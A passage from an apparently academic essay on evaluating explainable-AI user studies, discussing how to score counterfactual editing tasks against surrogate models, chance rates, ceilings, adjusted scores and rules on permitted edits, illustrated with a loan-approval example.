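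The extra difficulty of reasoning backwards doesn't explain why rules did much worse than weights on wine but not on mushrooms. Perhaps many participants followed the tree, but the tree didn't accurately describe the model.

### Scoring against the surrogate

Rawshan and colleagues scored participants' edits against the neural network. They could also have scored each edit against the surrogate *g*, which is the tree or the regression, by checking whether *g*(*x*′) ≠ *g*(*x*). They report only the network score for human edits, but they report both scores for edits from a computer model of their participants. The computer model's accuracy differed from people's by about 5.5 percentage points on typical conditions, so its results are only a guide to what participants may have done.

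The table shows the results for simulated edits that used the explanation on the screen. When shown weights, the simulated participant calculated how much to change an attribute to bring the total past zero. When shown rules, it moved an attribute past a threshold in the tree.

| Data | Explanation | Edits that flipped the surrogate | Edits that flipped the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Weights | 57.0% | 47.3% |
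| Wine | Rules | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Mushrooms | Rules | 69.4% | 49.0% |

(Crossing a threshold doesn't always flip even the surrogate, because both branches of a tree can lead to the same class.)

On wine, the two explanations are about even when edits are scored against the surrogate's output, given the margins of error. Weights are ahead by 14 points when edits are scored against the model's output. A researcher would conclude from the first score that people can apply either explanation about equally well, and from the second that weights are much better. Each conclusion would be correct for the output used in scoring.

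Rawshan and colleagues similarly conclude from the simulation that the rules did not represent the wine model's decision threshold properly. They also found that simulated edits succeeded more often when they went further past the surrogate's threshold. Human participants with rules made smaller changes than those with weights, probably because they remembered the exact thresholds. The instruction to change an attribute just enough would have encouraged them to stop there.

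The main score should use the model's output, and only that score is counterfactual simulation accuracy as defined here. The usual reason for showing someone an explanation is to help them understand the model, and an applicant who follows a faulty rule still doesn't get the loan. If an explanation leads people to make edits that don't work, the study should reveal that. Scoring against the surrogate is also reasonable for some purposes, since participants can only use what the researcher shows them and it seems unfair to mark them wrong for following a faulty explanation. The surrogate is the right standard if the question is whether people can read decision trees.

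### Why high fidelity doesn't settle the matter

The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the model. Rawshan and colleagues selected their cases so that each surrogate agreed with the model on 90% of them. For forward simulation, they considered it redundant to score participants against the surrogate as well as the model. It nearly is, because a participant's two scores can differ only on the 10% of cases where the surrogate and the model disagree, and so by at most 10 percentage points.

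No such limit applies to edits. Suppose that there are two classes and that the surrogate and the model agree on the original case. An edit then flips the surrogate. Whether it also flips the model depends entirely on whether the two agree on the *edited* case:

- If *f*(*x*′) = *g*(*x*′), the model has flipped too.
- If *f*(*x*′) ≠ *g*(*x*′), the model still gives its original output.

Fidelity on the original cases doesn't measure how often the tree and the model agree on the edited ones. In the wine simulation, they must have disagreed often. Even if every edit that flipped the model's prediction also flipped the tree's, only 54% (33.2/61.3) of the edits that flipped the tree's prediction would have flipped the model's.

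The loan example shows how this happens. With three attributes from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 possible applications, and the rule "approve if *I* ≥ 4" agrees with the bank's model on 84% of them. Agreement is 95% at an income of 0, because nearly all of those applicants are far from approval, and 100% at an income of 9 or 10, but only 55% at an income of 4.

A participant who follows the rule will raise the income to 4. The rule and the model both refuse 390 of the possible applications. If participants raise the income to 4 in each of these, they satisfy the rule every time and score 100% against the surrogate, but the model approves only 170 of the loans, or 44%. If they raise the income to 6 instead, the model approves 306, or 78%, although the participants have learned nothing more about the bank.

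Original cases span the whole range of the data, and many are so clear-cut that even a crude rule gets them right. Minimal edits land close to the surrogate's threshold, where a small error in the threshold's position matters most. Edits can also produce combinations of attributes that were rare in the data used to build the surrogate.

### Testing a surrogate on edited cases

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes a method that fits a small decision tree around one case and uses it to suggest changes. In its example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan, and the tree implies that an income just above 900 would change the decision. The evaluation measures whether the tree and the model agree on the original case ("hit") and on the changed case ("c-hit"), and a researcher running an editing study needs the second measure.

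White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measured a surrogate's error in locating the point where the model's prediction flips. They changed one attribute in small steps until the model's prediction flipped, then used the surrogate to estimate the change required. The error is the difference between the actual and estimated changes.

In one of their experiments with data on personal income, the surrogates classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of their estimated flip points fell within the chosen tolerance of the real ones. They found a larger gap for LIME's linear models on credit card data, where over 94% of classifications were correct but only 12% of the flip points were within tolerance. They acknowledge the possible objection that LIME wasn't designed to locate flip points, but a participant who sees LIME's weights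 in an editing task will still use them to do so.

Even an estimate within the tolerance can lead to a failed edit. In their worked example, a network predicts that a patient has diabetes. The surrogate estimates that the patient's standardised glucose value would have to fall by 0.512 to change the prediction. The actual figure is 0.557. The error of 0.045 is well within the tolerance of 0.25, but a participant who lowered glucose by the estimated amount would not change the prediction.

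Adding real flip points to the data used to fit a surrogate can make its estimates more accurate. When White and d'Avila Garcez did this, the share of estimates within tolerance rose from 57% to 77% on the diabetes data and from 54% to 81% on the breast cancer data, but stayed at 80% on the income data.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can learn about a language model they can't inspect by studying one they can. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes". Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how the answer shifted. For each pair of models, they calculated *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

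The median *r*² was .72 for the original answers and .45 for the shifts. Every pair of models agreed less about the effect of deleting a sentence than about the answer. The models agreed on answers partly because both got them right, and the gap reversed when Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered correctly. A surrogate and a model can likewise agree on most ordinary cases because both are usually right, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would respond to an edit in the same way.

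People can still make good use of an imperfect surrogate. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, a neural network that reads text, and the two agreed on 88.2% of a large set of hotel reviews, close to the 90% in the study by Rawshan and colleagues. Participants who had practised with the linear model's weights and a list of its most important words later flipped BERT's prediction for 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for those who had practised without explanations.

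The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but their tasks required different information from the surrogate. In the hotel study, participants could see BERT's prediction while they edited and keep going until it changed, so they needed to know which direction each word pushed the prediction. Participants in the wine study had one attempt, no feedback and an instruction to change as little as possible, so they needed an accurate threshold.

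### An experiment on explanation correctness

A gap between the surrogate and the model suggests that an explanation misled people, but doesn't prove it. A direct test would vary the explanation's correctness and keep everything else the same. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for forward simulation.

The study's 200 participants saw line charts and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to Class A or Class B. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made this stretch hard to find without help. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined the output. Depending on the group, the highlighted area overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same across groups. Participants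 practised on 20 charts with feedback and then did 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap of the heatmap with the true stretch | Participants | Forward simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, perhaps because people were already close to guessing. They interpret these results as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which the explanation stops being useful. With only four levels and such a wide interval, a steady decline that levels off near chance would fit the data about as well.

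With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right while many others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Faulty heatmaps therefore seem to have stopped people who could have learned the rule from learning it. Others failed even with correct heatmaps, so a researcher can't tell from a low score alone whether the explanation was faulty or the participant failed to learn from a correct one.

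Participants didn't reliably notice when the explanations were poor. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with correct heatmaps.

These percentages measure overlap, not fidelity. At 85% overlap, the heatmap was slightly out of place on every chart, whereas a surrogate with 85% fidelity gives the wrong output on 15% of cases. The researchers also simulated the AI with a rule they had written. Because every group saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the worst heatmaps were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place. No one edited a chart, so the size of the effect on counterfactual simulation accuracy is unknown.

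### When to report both scores

If the explanation is a surrogate that gives an output for any input, the researcher can score each edit against both the surrogate and the model. For the refused applicant with *I* = 3, *D* = 4 and *H* = 2, one edit can produce each combination:

| | The model flips | The model doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate flips | Raise income to 5 | Raise income to 4 |
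| The surrogate doesn't flip | Lower debt to 0 | Raise credit history to 3 |

Many edits like "raise income to 4" suggest that people can apply the explanation, but that it doesn't describe the model well enough where they use it. Many edits like "raise credit history to 3" suggest that people can't use the explanation or are ignoring it. Edits like "lower debt to 0" succeed without support from the rule. A participant may have learned about debt from earlier feedback, used prior knowledge about loans or been lucky.

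Both scores are most useful when a study compares two forms of explanation, as Rawshan and colleagues did with rules and weights. The tree and the regression had the same fidelity on the original cases, but one could still be less accurate on the cases people edited. If so, the difference in human performance reflects the quality of the two surrogates as well as the merits of rules and weights. The researcher can check this by calculating each surrogate's fidelity on the edited cases that participants submitted.

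It also helps to calculate the surrogate score for participants who saw no explanation. Some of their edits will satisfy the rule by chance, so only a higher score among participants who saw an explanation suggests that they were using the rule.

Explanations that highlight words or show similar examples may have no surrogate to score against, which leaves the model's output as the only standard. When there is a surrogate, such as a small tree or a weighted sum, scoring against it as well takes little extra work, because the researcher already has the edited cases and only needs to run them through it.

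## Success by guessing, habit or large changes

A researcher can score every edit correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the participant. The reasoning from a high score to understanding usually goes like this:

1. The participant reliably flips the model's output.
2. Only someone who knows how the attributes drive the output could do that.
3. So the participant understands the model.

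The data can show that a participant reliably flips the model's output. Concluding that this takes knowledge of the model requires assuming that people can't do nearly as well by guessing, repeating an earlier edit or changing an attribute as much as possible.

### How people choose an edit

Before their main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues interviewed 24 students who thought aloud while working on wine or mushroom cases, sometimes with weights or a decision tree on the screen and sometimes from memory. The researchers identified four strategies for the editing task, which require very different amounts of knowledge.

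Inverse calculation uses the weights on the screen. The participant works out how far the weighted total is from zero, picks the attribute with the largest weight and divides the distance by that weight. One student had a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for a mushroom's height, got "3 point something" and thought of lowering the height by 4. This takes careful arithmetic but no prior knowledge of the model, since the same steps work on any list of weights. The students couldn't do it without seeing the weights.

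In inverse feature attribution, the participant relies on a rough sense of which attributes raise or lower the output, and by how much. One student remembered that width "has always been a big positive factor" and planned to change it until the prediction seemed likely to flip. People can do this from memory, and this strategy comes closest to using the knowledge that the editing task is supposed to measure. But a participant may succeed by knowing only one influential attribute.

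Students who used threshold crossing relied on the decision tree. Some moved the attribute at the top of the tree (the root) past its threshold, which requires remembering only one attribute and one number. Others followed the case's path to the last condition before the predicted class (the leaf) and crossed that threshold instead. This required knowing the whole path, and students working from memory sometimes followed only part of it.

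The remaining strategy, which Rawshan and colleagues call the availability heuristic, was to repeat an edit from an earlier trial. One student reused "the previous strategy of increasing the alcohol value". Students had to remember their earlier edits to do this, but they received no feedback on whether those edits had worked.

In the researchers' computer simulation of their later participants, repeated edits flipped the network's prediction in 21–25% of wine trials and 31–33% of mushroom trials. Inverse feature attribution succeeded in 45–50% of trials, so knowing the attributes helped. Knowing the tree helped less. On wine, crossing a threshold in a remembered tree worked 29% of the time, about five percentage points more often than repeating an edit from memory. The simulation also suggests that people who had practised with rules fell back on repeated edits in about 43% of their trials.

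The simulated participant repeated an edit that it had already tried when aiming for the same class, and that edit may originally have come from one of the better strategies. The 21–33% figure therefore estimates how often a person can succeed by habit after learning something, and random guessing might do worse.

### Controlling a system without being able to describe it

Habit may also explain why Berry and Broadbent's participants could control a system but not answer questions about it. One system was a simulated sugar factory, in which participants set the number of workers. Production depended on that number, the previous round's production and a small random error. According to *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, researchers usually count a round as a success if production is within 1,000 tons of a 9,000-ton target, and they use separate questions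 to measure what participants consciously know.

*Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (Holt and Osman, 2017) reviews one explanation, which is that people remembered particular situations together with what they did in them, such as hiring a certain number of workers at a certain level of production. Actions that led to the target became easier to remember, and over time people mostly repeated those. A computer model based on this idea closely matches human behaviour with only two rules.

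This kind of learning depends on quick feedback and recurring similar situations, so it is a bigger concern in an editing study that shows participants whether each edit worked than in the study by Rawshan and colleagues. There are also other explanations. Holt and Osman mention a rival model of the factory task that learns which of several strategies to use, and it performed better when conditions changed. People may also have knowledge that they can't put into words.

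Studies of explainable AI have found similar gaps between performance and knowledge. None of the explanations that Arora and colleagues tested helped people predict the models' outputs, but some did help people edit reviews to lower a model's confidence. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest improvement in prediction. But if the result is right, an explanation can make people better at changing a model's output without making them better at forward simulation.

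In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict hourly bike rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But they correctly answered only 48% of the questions about how the model worked (guessing would give 20%) and about 33% of those about where it went wrong (guessing would give 17%).

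The researchers ask whether participants understood the model or just picked up rules that suited the task. They also raise the possibility that participants used what they already knew about weather and cycling. The same could happen in an editing study about loans, since most people know before seeing any explanation that banks prefer applicants with high incomes.

A group's average score can also rise even though many participants have missed the main fact about the system. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), people played a game in which they chose plants to feed a pack of aliens and tried to make the pack grow. In one experiment, players without explanations improved somewhat, although only 57% of them could identify the plant that mattered, compared with all of the players who received counterfactual explanations. The improvement in the group without explanations may have come entirely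 from the 57%, so the result doesn't prove that people succeeded without knowing which plant mattered.

A defender of the editing task could reply that being able to change the output is a kind of understanding. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) distinguishes functional understanding, which lets a person operate a system, from structural understanding, which is insight into how it works. Inferring understanding from the score is much more plausible if the claim is only about functional understanding. But even functional understanding should mean more than having one edit that happens to work on the cases in the study. A researcher could check for it by asking participants for a second successful edit to the same case, using a different attribute.

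### Pushing an attribute to its limit

The loan example from earlier shows that a person may need to know very little to succeed. The bank requires 2*I* − *D* + *H* to be at least 8. The first applicant has an income of 3, a debt of 4 and a credit history of 2, which gives a score of only 4.

Suppose a participant knows only that income and credit history help and that debt hurts. Any of these edits will get the applicant approved:

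- Raising income to 10 gives a sum of 18.
- Lowering debt to 0 gives a sum of 8.
- Raising credit history to 10 gives a sum of 12.

For this applicant, the participant only needs to know the direction of each attribute's effect, not that income counts double, where the threshold is or even which attribute matters most.

A participant who knows only that higher income helps can get any refused applicant approved. The bank refuses 515 of the 1,331 possible combinations. Setting income to 10 gets all 515 approved, because the sum is then at least 20 − 10 + 0 = 10, whatever the debt and credit history. Like Ruth with her credit scores, the participant could score 100% with that one edit.

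Knowing which way to change a feature isn't always enough to change the model's prediction. One student whom Rawshan and colleagues interviewed lowered a wine's alcohol value to its minimum, then realised that the feature's weight was too small to bring the total below zero. Whether large changes are a problem therefore depends on the model and the cases. Researchers can also limit the size of edits, but they should first find out how often uninformed edits succeed.

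### The chance rate and the ceiling

The chance rate is the accuracy that random edits made by a stated rule would reach on the same cases. In the loan example, the rule could be to pick one of the three attributes at random and change it to one of its ten other values at random. Each applicant would then have 30 equally likely edits.

For the first applicant, 12 of these edits flip the decision. Six set income to a value from 5 to 10, one sets debt to 0, and five set credit history to a value from 6 to 10. A person guessing at random would therefore succeed 40% of the time. The participant in the earlier example flipped 14 out of 40 cases, or 35%, which would be slightly worse than guessing if every case were like this one.

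Other applicants are much harder to flip:

| Applicant | Sum | Decision | Edits that flip it | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I* = 3, *D* = 4, *H* = 2 | 4 | Refuse | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| *I* = 0, *D* = 9, *H* = 0 | −9 | Refuse | 2 of 30 | 6.7% |
| *I* = 10, *D* = 0, *H* = 10 | 30 | Approve | 0 of 30 | 0% |

The second applicant needs an income of 9 or 10, because no change to debt or credit history alone can bring the sum up to 8. No single edit can get the third applicant refused, because even an income of 0 leaves a sum of 10, which is still above the threshold.

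If a study used these three applicants equally often, its chance rate would be the average of the three, or 15.6%. Its ceiling, the share of cases that at least one permitted edit can flip, would be two out of three, or 66.7%. Even someone who knew the bank's rule perfectly could score no higher, so a participant with 66.7% accuracy might look mediocre but would have made no avoidable mistakes.

Averaged over all 515 refused applicants, the chance rate is 34%. So in a study that used only these applicants, knowing a single fact about income would raise a participant's score from 34% to 100%. A score well above chance therefore doesn't prove that a participant has broad knowledge, only that they weren't guessing at random.

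In a study where participants change a few attributes with sliders, a researcher can find both the chance rate and the ceiling by running every permitted edit, or a fine grid of them, through the model. Texts have too many permitted edits to list. The researcher can still estimate a chance rate by applying a stated rule for random edits, such as replacing a random word with a random alternative. Searching for edits that flip the model's output gives only a lower limit for the ceiling, because the search may miss edits that work.

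### An adjusted score

One way to take both numbers into account is to ask how far a participant got from the chance rate towards the ceiling:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance rate) / (ceiling − chance rate)

An adjusted score of 0 means that the participant did as well as random edits would, and 1 means that they flipped every case that anyone could have flipped. A negative score means that they did worse than random edits. With the three applicants in the table, an accuracy of 40% becomes

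(0.400 − 0.156) / (0.667 − 0.156) ≈ 0.48.

If every case had been like the first applicant, the chance rate would have been 40% and the ceiling 100%, and the same accuracy would have been rescaled to 0.

This formula is adapted from statistics on agreement, where researchers have long corrected for chance, and is not a standard measure for editing tasks. If two doctors each diagnose most patients as healthy, they will often agree even if neither examines anyone. *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) gives the general form, which subtracts the expected score from both the observed score and the maximum, then divides the first result by the second.

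Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of this type, uses perfect agreement as the maximum. A variant that Cohen also considered uses the highest agreement possible given how often each doctor makes each diagnosis, which is closer to using a ceiling. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) similarly measures agreement above chance as a share of the greatest feasible amount. To evaluate language models, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives each test its own chance baseline, because raw agreement rates partly reflect the test's format.

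The main weakness of the adjusted score is that it depends on the rule for random edits, and there is no single correct rule. The table applies three rules to the same three applicants and the same accuracy of 40%:

| Rule for the comparison edits | Chance rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Any attribute, any new value | 15.6% | 0.48 |
| Any attribute, moved up or down by one or two points | 2.8% | 0.58 |
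| Any attribute, pushed as far as possible towards the other decision | 44.4% | −0.20 |

Small random edits might be the fairest comparison if the instructions tell participants to change as little as possible, but these edits rarely work, so they make participants look better. The edits in the last row choose only the attribute at random, so they represent a person who knows which way to change each attribute and nothing else. A participant who scores 40% has done badly compared with that person. Either of the other two rows is suitable for ruling out guessing, but the last row is needed to show that participants know thresholds or relative weights.

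The choice of rule can change which of two studies has the better result. Suppose another study uses only cases like the first applicant, and its participants score 65%. If random edits can set an attribute to any value, its adjusted score is 0.42, lower than the 0.48 above. If random edits move an attribute by only one or two points, its adjusted score is 0.62, higher than the corresponding 0.58.

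Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, found the same problem in research on clustering, which sorts items into groups. They used a formula of this kind to measure how similar two groupings were, and showed that the definition of a random grouping could change which pairs ranked as most similar. They recommended that researchers justify the definition they choose, which almost nobody did at the time.

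The problem is smaller within one study. If two groups of participants edit the same cases under the same limits, the group with the higher accuracy also has the higher adjusted score under any rule, and the choice of rule changes only the size of the difference. In the example with a chance rate of 15.6%, the formula roughly doubles every difference and its margin of error, so an uncertainty of 10 percentage points in accuracy becomes about 0.20 in the adjusted score.

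For these reasons, studies should report the adjusted score alongside the raw accuracy. If they also report the chance rate, the rule used to set it and the ceiling, readers can redo the calculation with a different rule.

### Whether editing is harder than forward simulation

Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are "inherently harder" than forward ones because people have to reason backwards. Their accuracy figures are weaker support for this than they appear, because the chart gives a chance level only for forward simulation, where random performance would be 50%. In the counterfactual editing task, random edits could succeed much less often, and some cases may be impossible to flip by changing one attribute.

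People who had practised with weights on the wine data predicted the network's output correctly in 72.3% of the trials that didn't show the weights, which is 0.45 of the way from chance (50%) to perfect accuracy. They flipped its output in 43.6% of editing trials, but the chance rate and ceiling for editing are unknown, and the comparison between the tasks depends on both. For example, if random edits flipped 10% of the wine cases and the ceiling were 85%, the editing result would also be 0.45 of the way from chance to the ceiling, and the tasks would look equally hard. If the chance rate were 25% and the ceiling 100%, the editing result would be only 0.25 of the way, and editing would look much harder.

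Chance is a less convincing explanation for people who had practised with rules. They predicted 74.8% of wine cases correctly when they could see the tree, which is about halfway from chance to perfect accuracy, but flipped only 26.8%. Even with a chance rate of zero, their flipping score would be halfway to its ceiling only if that ceiling were about 54%, meaning that nearly half of the cases were impossible to flip. The ceiling can't be much lower than that, because one simulated strategy succeeded on about 50% of wine trials. It would be a considerable coincidence for the true values to fall in such a narrow range.

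*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* provides better evidence that counterfactual questions are harder. Its 271 participants saw how five friends had rated ten restaurants and answered questions about a system that recommends a restaurant to the group. For a counterfactual question, they had to pick the answer that would change the recommendation. Participants who saw no explanations answered 52% of the counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 73% of the forward simulation questions and 82% of the questions about whether a recommendation was correct.

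The questions about correctness had two possible answers, while the others had at least four. If the others had exactly four, with one right, the scores adjusted for guessing would be 0.36 for counterfactual questions and 0.64 for both forward simulation and correctness questions. The adjustment would therefore remove the apparent difference between forward simulation and correctness questions, but not the difference between forward simulation and counterfactual questions.

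Having more than four options wouldn't close that gap either, because correcting for chance can't raise the counterfactual score above 0.52, and the forward simulation score can't be below 0.64. Each participant answered only two questions of each type and chose from a list instead of coming up with an edit. But the result supports the idea that people find it harder to reason about what would change an output than to predict the output. It is unclear how much of the difference in the wine and mushroom results comes from this difficulty and how much comes from chance rates and ceilings.

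### Understanding the model but failing to flip it

A participant can also fail a trial despite understanding the rule. Suppose a participant knows the bank's rule exactly but miscalculates the first applicant's sum as 5 instead of 4. To change as little as possible, the participant raises credit history by three points, from 2 to 5, expecting a sum of 8. The true sum is 7, so the bank still refuses and the trial scores 0. Another participant who knows only that higher income helps would score 1 by setting income to 10.

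The students interviewed struggled with the arithmetic. One found the exact calculation too complicated and had trouble deciding when the total was close to zero. Another, who did not have the weights on the screen, called the calculation "quite challenging" and did not expect to finish it.

In the simulation of forward trials, a simulated participant who approximately multiplied and added the weights shown on the screen was right about 65% of the time on mushrooms but only 49% on wine, which is no better than chance. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference to the wine data's larger numbers, which are harder to work with mentally. On both datasets, predictions calculated from the weights matched the network's in 90% of cases, so a person with a calculator could have done much better.

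A misleading surrogate can have the same effect. The participant who trusted its threshold chose the best attribute and the right direction, but raised the first applicant's income only to 4.

Researchers can reduce these failures by giving participants a calculator, or by showing the weighted total and updating it as they move a slider. Either aid makes the task easier and more of a test of whether the explanation is accurate, which won't suit every study. A simpler option is to record which attribute each participant changed, in which direction and by how much. The participant who raised credit history to 5 and the one who raised income to 4 moved the sum towards approval, whereas a participant who raised debt moved it the wrong way. All three score 0, but only the edit to debt suggests a wrong idea of how the bank decides.

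## Which edits participants may make

The rules on edits affect both the chance rate and the ceiling. They can also determine whether a participant succeeds or fails with the same knowledge. For example, a participant who knows only that income helps can get every refused applicant approved by setting income to 10, but only if the researcher permits such a large change.

### One attribute or several

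The first applicant in the loan example has an income of 3, a debt of 4 and a credit history of 2, and the model approves when 2*I* − *D* + *H* is at least 8. Suppose a participant wants to raise income by one point and credit history by two. Both changes together raise the sum from 4 to 8, and the model approves. If the rules allow only one change, as in the study by Rawshan and colleagues, the participant must drop one. Either change alone raises the sum to only 6, so the trial scores 0.

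Allowing several changes lets participants reverse some decisions that no single change could. For example, no single edit can get the applicant with *I* = 10, *D* = 0 and *H* = 10 refused, but setting income to 0 and credit history to 7 lowers the sum to 7, which results in a refusal.

Letting participants change several attributes can also make guessing much easier. Randomly changing one attribute gets the first applicant approved 40% of the time, whereas choosing random new values for all three succeeds 61% of the time. For the applicant with *I* = 0, *D* = 9 and *H* = 0, the success rate rises from 6.7% to the same 61%, because replacing all three values leaves nothing of the original case. Accuracy is therefore not comparable between studies that allow one change and studies that allow several.

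### How far an attribute may move

Suppose a participant knows only that debt counts against an applicant, and lowers the first applicant's debt as far as the slider allows. If the slider runs from 0 to 10, the sum reaches 8 and the edit succeeds. If the researcher has limited the slider to 1 to 9 to exclude rare values, the sum reaches only 7 and the same strategy fails.

In their tutorial, Rawshan and colleagues told participants the range of each attribute, such as 9.3% to 12.0% for alcohol and 0.5 to 0.85 grams per litre for sulphates. These ranges evidently didn't cover every wine, since a sample wine in the same tutorial had 1.1 grams of sulphates. When a case starts outside the stated range, the researcher has to decide whether participants may leave the value there or move it further out. The chance rate and the ceiling should be calculated with the same limits as the participants'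 sliders.

### Numerical and categorical attributes

To edit a numerical attribute, a participant has to choose an amount as well as a direction. Suppose a participant thinks the first applicant needs a better credit history and raises it from 2 to 5. The sum is 7 and the bank refuses. If the form instead offers only "poor" (coded as 2) and "good" (coded as 8), the participant switches to "good", the sum is 10, and the bank approves. The participant's belief is the same in both cases, but the amount in the second case is set by the form.

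People may also find categorical attributes easier to reason about than numerical ones. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses three numerical attributes (units of alcohol, body weight and duration of drinking) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty).

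Participants in this study made no edits. They predicted whether the app would put a person over or under the limit, which is forward simulation. They made predictions for 40 people and received feedback, then for 40 others without feedback. In the second set, each question specified which attribute to consider.

In both sets, participants were more accurate on questions about gender than on those about any other attribute. In the second set, the difference between gender and weight was large (0.96 standard deviations). Participants were also more accurate on questions about the stomach than on those about weight or duration, but the stomach's advantage over units was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy improved from the first set to the second only for the two categorical attributes, gender and the stomach.

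Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of distinct values an attribute has may matter more than whether it is categorical. In their materials, duration had 60 values, weight had 36, and gender and stomach fullness had two each.

The way the study selected cases offers another explanation. It used a case for a gender question only if switching the person's gender would move that person across the limit. The app's formula gives a woman a higher alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every woman in those questions must have been over the limit and every man under it. A participant who noticed this could answer all of them correctly without looking at anything else. Weight offered no such shortcut, because heavy and light people could be on either side of the limit. The results are therefore weak evidence that people would be better at *editing* categorical attributes. Researchers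 who use both categorical and numerical attributes can check this by reporting accuracy and the chance rate separately for each attribute.

### Attributes that nobody can change

Suppose a bank's model rejects Alice, aged 62, but would approve an identical applicant aged 45. A participant who lowers her age to 45 flips the model's output and scores 1. If the researcher locks the age field, the same participant may fail to think of another edit that works and therefore score 0.

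There is a good case for locking age when the study is about helping applicants because, as Warren and colleagues point out, telling someone to "reduce your age to get a loan" is not very useful. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) left personal and demographic attributes out of its loan model, partly because applicants can't act on them and partly because they could introduce bias.

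But a participant who lowers Alice's age has understood something important about the model. An auditor looking for age discrimination would want to know whether an explanation helps people notice it, and a study that locks the age field can't show that. Whether participants may edit age should depend on whether the study is about understanding the model or about changing one's own outcome.

Some attributes can change in only one direction. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of how long someone has owned a home, which can only increase. A slider that moves only upwards would enforce this while still letting a participant suggest that a young applicant wait two years.

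The researcher has to set these rules before the study. If participants could edit age freely, counting those edits as failures afterwards would be unfair, because some participants would have found another edit if they had known they needed one.

### Combinations that don't occur in the data

An edited case can have a possible value for each attribute and still be unlike any real case. Suppose nobody in the bank's records combines an income of 7 or more with a credit history of 0. The applicant with *I* = 0, *D* = 9 and *H* = 0 can be approved only by raising income to 9 or 10, and a rule against unseen combinations would forbid both edits. Under that rule, a participant who made either edit would be marked wrong even though the model would approve the applicant, and no allowed edit could flip the decision.

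The argument for forbidding edits that create unseen combinations is that the model learned nothing about such cases, so its output there may be arbitrary. The argument against is that the model gives an output for them anyway, which is why Hase and Bansal kept their strange film reviews. A participant also has to know the data, in addition to the model, to follow such a rule. If the interface doesn't block or flag unseen combinations, participants will break the rule without realising it.

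Letting participants edit only one attribute makes odd combinations of values more likely, because attributes often change together in real life. Someone whose income triples will usually have different debts and a different credit history too.

A case can also look implausible because the model behaves oddly. The loan model that VanNostrand and colleagues trained refused one applicant but would have approved the same person with a lower income and a larger loan. Of their 252 participants, 69 expressed confusion about why the explanations suggested particular values. In an editing task, many people would never try such an edit, and a researcher who removed it as unrealistic would hide how the model actually behaves.

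### Measuring the size of an edit

For one numerical attribute, edit size is usually the change divided by the attribute's range:

edit size = |*x*′ − *x*| / (maximum − minimum)

Raising income from 3 to 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 has a size of 0.2. Dividing by the range matters when attributes have different units. In the wine study, a change of 0.2 in pH would cover about half of the stated range, while a change of 0.2 in sulphur dioxide, which ran from 14 to 93.2 milligrams per litre, would cover about 0.25%. The size depends on which range the researcher uses. Lowering the sample wine's sulphates from 1.1 to 0.6 would have a size of 1.43 on the stated range, which means the change is larger than the range itself.

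A change to a categorical attribute has no natural size. Counting it as 1 is a convention that makes switching from an empty stomach to a full one equal to raising income from 0 to 10.

When an edit changes several attributes, the researcher can count them, add up their sizes, or take the square root of the sum of the squared sizes (the straight-line distance). These measures can disagree. Two ways to get the first applicant approved are to raise credit history by four points, or to raise it by two and lower debt by two:

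| Edit | Attributes changed | Sum of sizes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise credit history from 2 to 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Raise credit history from 2 to 4 and lower debt from 4 to 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The first edit is smaller by the count, the second is smaller by distance, and they tie on the sum.

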